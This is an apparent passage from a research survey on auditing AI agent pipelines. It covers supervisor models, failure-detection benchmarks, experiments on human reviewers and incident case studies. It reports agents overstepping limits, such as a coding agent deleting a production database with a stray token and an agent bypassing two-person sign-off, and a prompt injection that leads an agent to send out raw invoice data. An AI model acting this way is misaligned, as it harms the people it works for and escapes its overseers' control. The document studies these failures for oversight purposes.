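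DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, had produced 41 of the 62 failures with reasoning switched off. With reasoning at its maximum, it was one of the two best supervisors, though it wrote thousands of words of reasoning before each decision. A company may therefore not need a larger model to supervise its agents.

In this test, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than in most working pipelines. If only 5% of runs failed, a supervisor that steps into 3 of 25 good runs would intervene mostly in good runs. Its interventions in good runs did almost no harm in the simulated shop, but a needless email or refund could cost a real shop money.

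### When a failure can be caught

An auditor can look for problems before a run starts, while it is under way or after it ends. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for each stage because different evidence is available at each one.

Before a run, an auditor can see only the task and the tools and permissions the agent has been given. In the test, the auditor has to identify which of these permissions the task doesn't need. Flagging every permission scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A rule-based scanner scored 0.65, and a language model scored slightly higher. On one of the six data sources, flagging every permission except the first one listed scored a perfect 1.0, because the needed permission always came first.

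During a run, the test is whether the steps so far can predict failure. Zhao and colleagues set an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning. On 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, no method reached it, even with the complete run. On 376 coding runs, a method that used the dependencies between steps scored 0.74 after a quarter of the run. A model given only the run's size scored 0.79, since failed coding runs tended to be shorter, so the 0.74 may not show that the method can detect failures early. The number of steps in the first quarter of a run also reveals the run's total length, which isn't available during live monitoring.

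In this test, a model has to identify the faulty step after a run has ended. On 126 runs from Who&When, the collection with human labels, GPT-5.5 named the labelled step 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. Newer models have not solved the problem, though some of the mismatches between the models' answers and the labels may be due to the labels.

The results suggest that a specific check just before an irreversible action, such as requiring a photo before a refund, is a more promising way to prevent omissions than a general warning that a run looks bad.

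### Where replay stops working

ReplayRCA is easier to run than an audit of a deployed pipeline because it runs entirely in software that the researchers control. A company can copy its own database, but it usually can't restore an outside payment service to its state during the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run because it had received too many requests. Recorded replies help only up to the changed step. After that, the agent may ask a question it never asked in the original run, and the log won't contain an answer.

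The shop could replay the refund in a test copy of its pipeline, using a simulated payment service so that no money is sent. The replay would start just before the summary, with "no photo attached" added. The shop would also need to undo all the effects of the original mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an earlier error has already changed the database, correcting only the text that the agent reads creates a situation that would never have occurred.

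Companies that use a model through an online service may be unable to reproduce its behaviour exactly. They can compare success rates over many continuations instead, but this takes more runs when a failure is intermittent. Canale and Soulis looked for failures in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only three consistent ones in 210 attempts. When they restarted those three, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time with nothing changed, which left little for a repair to improve. As agents improve, more of their failures may be intermittent.

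Even a well-tested repair may not correct the original cause. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the payment can rescue the run, and either repair alone gets full credit. But correcting the payment doesn't stop the agent from skipping the policy again for the next customer. To prevent a repeat, an auditor has to change the pipeline and test it on new tasks, as Ma and colleagues did with their repaired workflows.

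People are the hardest part of a pipeline to replay. The manager who approved the refund can't forget the case, and if an auditor shows her a corrected summary, she will probably guess what the test is about, so her answer would be weak evidence of what she would have done originally. The shop could instead give new cases to several managers, show half the managers "damage reported" and the other half "damage reported, no photo attached", and compare how many refunds each group approves.

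## Experiments on people who review agents' work

Experiments on people who review agents' work treat the human reviewer as a component of the pipeline that can fail. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, and varied how much evidence each volunteer saw.

### What reviewers see before they approve

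In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved. A reviewer has to connect the file with the rows copied into it and with the user's original restriction to see the problem.

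Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
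| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, may have helped further. The adjusted gain over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fuller interfaces.

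The experiment assumed that the stated consequences were correct. A real pipeline has to determine the consequences itself. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on such a program won't see any consequences it misses.

### Silent defects that passed the checks

Reviewers can also miss a fault even when they have everything they need to find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in another two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs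 or question the agent before handing the code over.

They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops members who attend several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
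| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence hardly varied, although success rates ranged from 8% to 75%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so an auditor learns little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

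Most participants who missed a defect had looked for one. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. In 40 tasks, they checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other tasks in other ways.

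In the billing task, the code ignored refunds, and a reviewer could run checks without finding this error. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal it, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work, so nearly all of these reviews would look diligent in a log that counted checks.

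Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although the advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect.

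Participants' success rate rose from 28% on their first three tasks to 51% on the next three, which they started after seeing their earlier results. More of them recognised the defect, although they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

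The 39% also depends on which six defects the researchers planted.

### Displays of an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

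In the first experiment, participants supervised three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Participants found the step-by-step record long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they didn't follow up.

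The second study tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

- A flowchart of the agent's steps: participants identified 39% of the wrong answers.
- A written summary with links to screenshots: 52%.
- A checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the agent's assumptions: 65%.

The ranking of the displays is tentative because each was used with different tasks. Participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a plan easy to approve but hides mistakes in carrying it out. However, some participants struggled to make sense of the checklist without seeing the process, and the checklist also took the longest to use.

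For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

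The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The samples are small. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. In the refund case, a green tick beside "damage" would probably mislead the manager more than the summary alone did.

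### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. A good reviewer pays attention, understands what the agent is doing, and is skilled in the underlying work, but gets less practice when the agent does that work. Attention drifts because most approval requests are routine, and repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop examining what they approve. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

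The last step of the argument is a conjecture that none of these experiments tested. People in the experiments did approve work they had not adequately examined, but the experiments took place in single sessions, which are too short to measure a loss of skill. Some results are evidence against a simple version of the argument. Dissanayake's participants improved in the second round, and those who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the others. But the improvement followed feedback on their mistakes, which many reviewers at work never get.

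*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides longer-term evidence from 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents submitted to GitHub projects. The 400 reviewers had each handled at least ten such changes, some over as long as 178 days. The paper reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over time. This is consistent with habituation, but approval should also rise if agents improve or if reviewers learn which agents to trust.

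*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a pipeline that sends a reviewer 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous request among hundreds of routine ones. Hossain's volunteers took roughly 35 seconds per item when they had full evidence. At that rate, 500 requests would take almost five hours of unbroken reading.

Some people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

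Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays help but can't cure fatigue or supply missing expertise. The third Magentic-UI study supports them, since a carefully designed interface did not change how many errors participants caught. Hossain's results favour the opposing view, that better displays will solve the problem, because fuller evidence more than halved unsafe approvals. The results may differ because Hossain's volunteers with the basic prompt had no way to see the violation, while the Magentic-UI participants already had the full record.

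### The case for keeping the checkpoint

Reviewers who miss many errors can still prevent a lot of harm. Even with the most basic prompt, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests and only 8% of legitimate ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 defects that had passed the automatic checks.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared human approval with two alternatives. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and about 40% of the overreaching actions went ahead. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically, and about 46% went ahead. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such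 as spending money or deleting something, and about 60% went ahead.

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved every action. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

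Human checkpoints also block legitimate requests. Half the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers who performed as they did with the best interface would stop about eight of them but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Reviewers who rarely see unsafe requests would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, safe and unsafe. This is a reason to reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse and to enforce simple rules in software.

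Human review is often not the most direct remedy either. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs and judge which controls could have addressed each fault. It judged that human review could have helped in 31 runs, but never picked it as the most direct control. These are a model's predictions about runs that involved no people. The analysis also found that evidence against the error was available before the failure in 68 of the runs, and that agents had acted on it in only seven. A reviewer could help a good deal if shown the evidence that agents had ignored.

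### How much review two similar systems needed

A company can also have people review only the cases an agent is likely to get wrong. How much review this takes depends on how well the agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues measured this for 16 systems on 750 clinical audits in *READY or Not* (2026). In one kind of audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A human reviews any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

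If c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the accuracy of those answers, and h the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on R was at least 76%. Working alone on the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The reported figures imply these sums:

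GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.9 = 0.828

Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

Sonnet 5's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes, so its answers that were accepted without review were more accurate. A test of accuracy alone would have rated the two systems as equal. The share of cases sent for review at a single target is still a rough measure, because some systems state only a few distinct levels of confidence and can't be set to send only as many cases as the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

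The study had no human reviewers. It assumed a value of 0.9 for h, which looks optimistic given the experiments described above. Hossain's volunteers made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the best interface, and the Magentic-UI participants did so 77.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 would qualify only if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and the minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, so only Sonnet 5 would qualify with reviewers who were right 77% of the time. Clinicians might do better than these participants, but they would receive the cases that the agent was least sure about, which are probably harder than average.

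Routing by confidence also misses errors that don't lower the agent's confidence. In the refund case, the summary model could have assigned full confidence to "damage reported", which was true.

### What to examine at a checkpoint

An auditor can start by working out what evidence would reveal a violation of each condition the approval is supposed to guarantee, then checking whether the reviewer's screen shows it. In the refund case, that evidence is the image tool's report. The auditor should also find out where each item on the screen comes from, since a tick based on the agent's own account is not an independent check.

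To judge whether reviewers have enough time, the auditor can time a few careful reviews and multiply the average time by the daily number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking approvals per hour, time per review and the age of the queue. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the pipeline, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reviews that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex are a warning sign.

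The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and ideally to pause the workflow, withdraw the agent's access or reverse an action. Formal authority may not be enough if refusing has bad consequences for the reviewer, as it did for the simulated reviewers who checked less when a vice-president had reported the outage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work or have volume targets. Some Magentic-UI participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission, which a yes-or-no choice doesn't allow.

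After a reviewer refuses a request, the auditor should check whether the agent stopped or reworded the request and asked again. After an approval, the auditor should check whether the agent carried out exactly the action the reviewer saw. Hossain's system ties each approval to the reviewed details and checks again if they change.

Finally, the auditor needs a record of refusals, with the reason for each and what happened next. If the refusal rate falls, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The pipeline must block these requests even if a reviewer approves them. A small test gives only a rough estimate. For example, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have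 a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse it to judge performance.

The shop could test the manager by planting refunds without photos in her queue. But until her screen shows the image tool's report, a low score would be evidence of a problem with the screen rather than with her reviewing.

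## Reports from deployed systems

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how much companies rely on human review in practice, which experiments with volunteers can't show. Their study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (MAP), combines an online survey with interviews of 20 development teams.

### How companies run their agents

The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew 306 valid responses. The main results cover only the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each figure is based on fewer than 86 answers.

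| Practice | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| An LLM judge checks the outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | 31 |

The paper gives the first limit as both "at most 10" and "fewer than 10". Its abstract says 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that 23 of 31 used human checks. With so few answers, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical. They probably weren't, since many came from the researchers' own networks and events.

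Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so an auditor could map most of the handoffs before opening a trace. Seventeen had written their own agent software instead of using a standard framework, so their logs may have little in common. Fifteen had no benchmark for their system. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, learned of mistakes only through late consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals.

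Teams that used an LLM judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of its high-confidence cases. The random sample is worth copying because it can catch confident errors that routing by confidence misses.

A person can read ten steps in full, though a long task may consist of many ten-step stretches. Newer models can work unaided for longer, so the step counts may already be out of date. MAP also relies on builders' accounts of their own systems and didn't measure how many errors their reviewers caught.

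### What 695 reported incidents contain

For their taxonomy of failures between people and agents, Wang and colleagues took 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, tag and title and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They then read the linked news reports and dropped 255 cases, for example because no deployed agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong.

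Two researchers derived 12 types of failure from a first set of 200 incidents and revised the definitions over more than 16 rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure types. They coded autonomy as high if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or watched. Six of the failure types relate most directly to handoffs, and an incident can count under several types.

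| Type of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| The failure is visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Permission for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
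| An attempt to stop the agent or return control to a person fails | 42 | 17 |

These counts don't measure how often errors spread through a pipeline or how often an approval step was missing. The 152 unnoticed errors include some that an agent carried into its next steps and others in finished documents that a person read and believed. In one case where an error spread, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

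Most cases of missing approval are among the 60 late discoveries, which also include actions too fast to stop. At a financial firm, an attacker's routine-sounding request led an agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the export required no approval. Wang and colleagues count another approval failure in a different row, under permission that extends to other purposes. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An audit that checked only whether Amazon had an approval rule would have missed this failure.

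The searches also missed many incidents. The researchers screened 280 of the records that their searches had not returned, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the two databases contain about 230 more such incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing types, so the list of types looks more complete than the counts.

Most of the incidents are of little use for auditing pipelines, because in 453 of them (65%) a person took part in each contribution, as in an ordinary chatbot conversation. The collection includes failures that happened entirely between agents only if they reached people.

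### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

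The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file.

| Handoff | What passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Railway to PocketOS | A token that Crane wanted for managing web domains | The token could also delete storage, and Crane didn't know |
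| PocketOS to agent | A staging task, and files that included the token | An agent on a staging task could reach a key to production |
| PocketOS and Cursor to agent | Written rules against destructive actions | The agent could still carry them out |
| Agent to Railway | A command to delete a volume, with a valid token | Railway's programming interface (API) obeyed at once |
| Railway's API to backups | The same deletion | The volume's backups disappeared from view too |
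| PocketOS to its customers | Data restored from a three-month-old copy | Rental companies had no record of people arriving to collect cars |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway later recovered the data. By then, Crane had spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace or a single project, but admits that the setup process didn't make this option obvious. Neither limit restricts a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so a token limited to the production project might still have allowed the deletion.

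Several component tests could have found part of the problem. PocketOS could have created a domain token in a test account and tried to delete a volume with it. Railway could have compared its API with its dashboard, which delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it. Another test could have given the agent a credential error and a stray token to see whether it stopped and asked. A restore drill would have shown where the backups were.

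According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had evaluations for this. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. If the chief executive meant these tests, they covered a different agent from the one that made the deletion call.

Auditors can see how the parts combined only by examining the whole path. Railway's API handled the valid token as it always had, and customers' deployment scripts relied on that behavior. The token had more permissions than its purpose required, but it became dangerous once an agent could read it. If the agent's later explanation is right, the missing delay mattered because the agent had mistaken production storage for staging storage. Any one of a separate approval for deletions, a token without deletion rights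 or a 48-hour delay would probably have prevented the loss. Railway has since added the delay to its API and to the deletion of backups.

Crane treats the agent's written explanation as a confession, but an auditor would want the trace instead. The rule the agent quotes is also narrower than he suggests, since it forbids only destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so nobody outside the company can tell whether there was no human checkpoint, someone had switched it off, or someone approved the command without understanding it.

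### Invented quotations in a news article

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that its source, Scott Shambaugh, had never said or written. Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used plotting library, had rejected code from an apparent AI agent and then found a blog post attacking him by name. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces the fullest account of the error, a statement by Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters. A person rather than an agent moved text between the AI tools, but the handoffs resemble those in agent pipelines.

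1. **Blog to first tool.** Edwards wanted exact passages from Shambaugh's blog for his outline. He tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, which refused because the post described harassment.
2. **Blog to ChatGPT.** He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
3. **ChatGPT to outline.** He came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and it entered his notes as quotation.
4. **Outline to draft.** Ill with COVID and rushing to finish, he didn't compare the quotations with the blog.
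5. **Draft to co-author.** His colleague Kyle Orland trusted him to supply accurate quotations.
6. **Draft to publication.** The article appeared on Friday 13 February. Nobody from the site had contacted Shambaugh.
7. **Article to readers.** Readers and Shambaugh noticed that the quotations weren't in the blog.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site removed the article later that Friday. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, described the incident as a breach of the site's rules on AI and apparently isolated. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* points out that the note doesn't explain how the quotations got past fact-checking. The sixth step is therefore almost undocumented, although an editor might have caught the error there.

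A short program could have caught this by searching for each quotation in the blog post. Testing how accurately ChatGPT extracts quotations might not have helped, because Edwards had asked it a different question. The first tool's refusal could have passed a safety test, but the full path shows that it led to the use of a second tool, and that a paraphrase became a quotation on its way into the notes. Everybody then relied on the notes, so the article's second author did not provide an independent check.

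In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh first guessed that a model had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and had made up plausible quotations. Edwards says he pasted the text in. The published words fit either explanation, but giving the model access to the page would have solved only the problem Shambaugh suspected. Edwards's account is better informed, though it relies on his memory of a day when he had a fever.

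Ars Technica later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Another reporter could make the same mistake unless the site also checks quotations against their sources.

Review by a second organisation can also miss such errors. A report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government, priced at A$440,000, contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Emails published by DEWR, the employment department that commissioned the report, show a plan that gave the department one day to comment and Deloitte another to go through the comments before the final version of July 2025. An academic outside both organisations found the errors, and DEWR asked Deloitte for an urgent response after a journalist passed the concerns on. The news site Region reports that a corrected version published on 3 October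 removed more than a dozen of the errors.

### A weak search result

People rarely write up failures that cause no public harm, but a Sentry engineer describes one in the company's *Debugging multi-agent AI*. The engineer built a system in which one agent argues for a technical proposal, a second argues against it, and a third reads both briefs and is meant to write a balanced analysis, but the analyses kept favoring one side.

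The cause was the second agent's web search. Its search terms matched the available material poorly, so it got one generic result, while the first agent got three or four solid facts per query. The third agent then gave more weight to the better-sourced brief, which was reasonable given what it had received. No step reported an error, and the engineer found the fault only by reading each tool's output in the trace.

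A component test of the search tool with the tester's own queries could have passed, because the problem was in the queries the agent wrote. A test of the second agent's complete brief might have caught the problem if somebody had checked the number of sources. To see why the final analysis was lopsided, the engineer had to compare the evidence behind both briefs. The engineer noticed the bias because they had opinions on the topics, and a user who asked because they didn't know the answer probably would have missed it.

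Sentry sells the kind of monitoring tools the post recommends. The example is believable, but it comes from the engineer's own trial project and doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Audits of live pipelines

No operator or outside auditor appears to have published an audit that follows tasks through a live agent pipeline from request to result and reports both its method and findings. Pan and colleagues say they are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as follow-up work. The incident record in *When Errors Become Narratives* comes from a deployed system, but it starts from known incidents, so it can't show what an audit of ordinary tasks would find.

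*LEDGER* (2026) presents an audit tool that links each claim an agent makes to the evidence for it. The researchers ran two case studies themselves in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In one, the agent cleaned and analyzed air-quality data, and in the other it changed some code. The studies show how a reviewer could trace a reported finding back through tables and a plot to the source data, but no customer or human approver took part.

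Poor records may be one reason for the gap. Nian and colleagues argue that auditors can't confidently answer their questions about most deployed systems, because records of approvals, retries and handoffs between agents are often missing or incomplete. Companies also have little to gain from publishing their own faults. Some have presumably done such audits and kept the results private.

The closest public example is HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), in which the police inspectorate examined how Britain's West Midlands Police had assessed the risk of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The assessment cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The inspectors collected documents and interviewed those involved, one of whom said the false match came from a search with Microsoft's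 AI assistant Copilot, according to the website Commsrisk.

The force's leaders had given a different explanation. In a letter quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, the chief constable wrote that he and an assistant chief constable had understood that the match came from Google. The claim's origin had been lost between the person who ran the search and the leaders who answered for it. Testing Copilot could have shown that it sometimes invents matches, but not that the leaders believed Copilot was not involved. The inspection followed one AI error through an organisation of people, so it supports the method but does not show what an audit of a pipeline of agents would find.

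### What public incidents leave out

Suppose that agents perform n tasks, a share p of the tasks fail, and a share q of the failures reach a public database. The number of incidents in the database is then about

k = n × p × q

Researchers know only how many incidents became public. Ten public incidents could come from a million tasks with a 1% failure rate if one failure in a thousand became public, or from a million tasks with a 0.1% failure rate if one in a hundred did.

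Comparisons between types of failure have the same problem. In the taxonomy, 54 of the 60 failures that nobody could stop in time occurred at high autonomy. Agents that act alone may well fail this way more often, but journalists may also be more likely to report a deleted database than a premature notification. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common each type is.

The incident databases contain almost no errors that were caught in time. If a reviewer in one of MAP's systems rejects a bad answer, for example, there is no incident to report. The databases therefore show many checkpoints that failed and hardly any that worked, so they aren't enough to determine whether human review is worthwhile.

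The entries in both databases also omit most of what an auditor needs, including how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. In a sample of 36 entries with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both databases.

Full traces can reveal causes that no incident report would mention. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed Magentic-One runs from Who&When. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the orchestrating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed a different agent in most of these 26 runs. These were benchmark runs, but if the same thing happened in a deployed system, a customer could report only that the agent had given a wrong answer.

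## Component tests and whole-pipeline audits compared

Auditing a whole task requires a complete run, a good record of the run and someone to read it. Testing one component can take a few seconds. A company with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each, and there are serious arguments for favoring either one.

### The case for examining the whole

Software engineers have long known that components that work on their own can fail when used together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites older research on features that clash when combined, and on faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings.

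*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of this for agents. Suppose that one of the shop's agents can read customers' bank details but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send outside email but can't read bank details. Neither can leak the details alone, but together they can. Let u be reading the details, v sending email and f leaking the details, and let C(S) be everything that agents with the capabilities in S can reach. Then

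C({u}) = {u} and C({v}) = {v}, but C({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

The problem arises because the leak requires two capabilities at once. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, combining two safe agents could never give them a capability that neither could reach alone.

The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. An auditor could find this one without running the pipeline, by comparing the two agents' permissions. This comparison helps less when the failure depends on what the agents do, as when Ma and colleagues' service agents each stayed within their own limit but together exceeded the shared cap.

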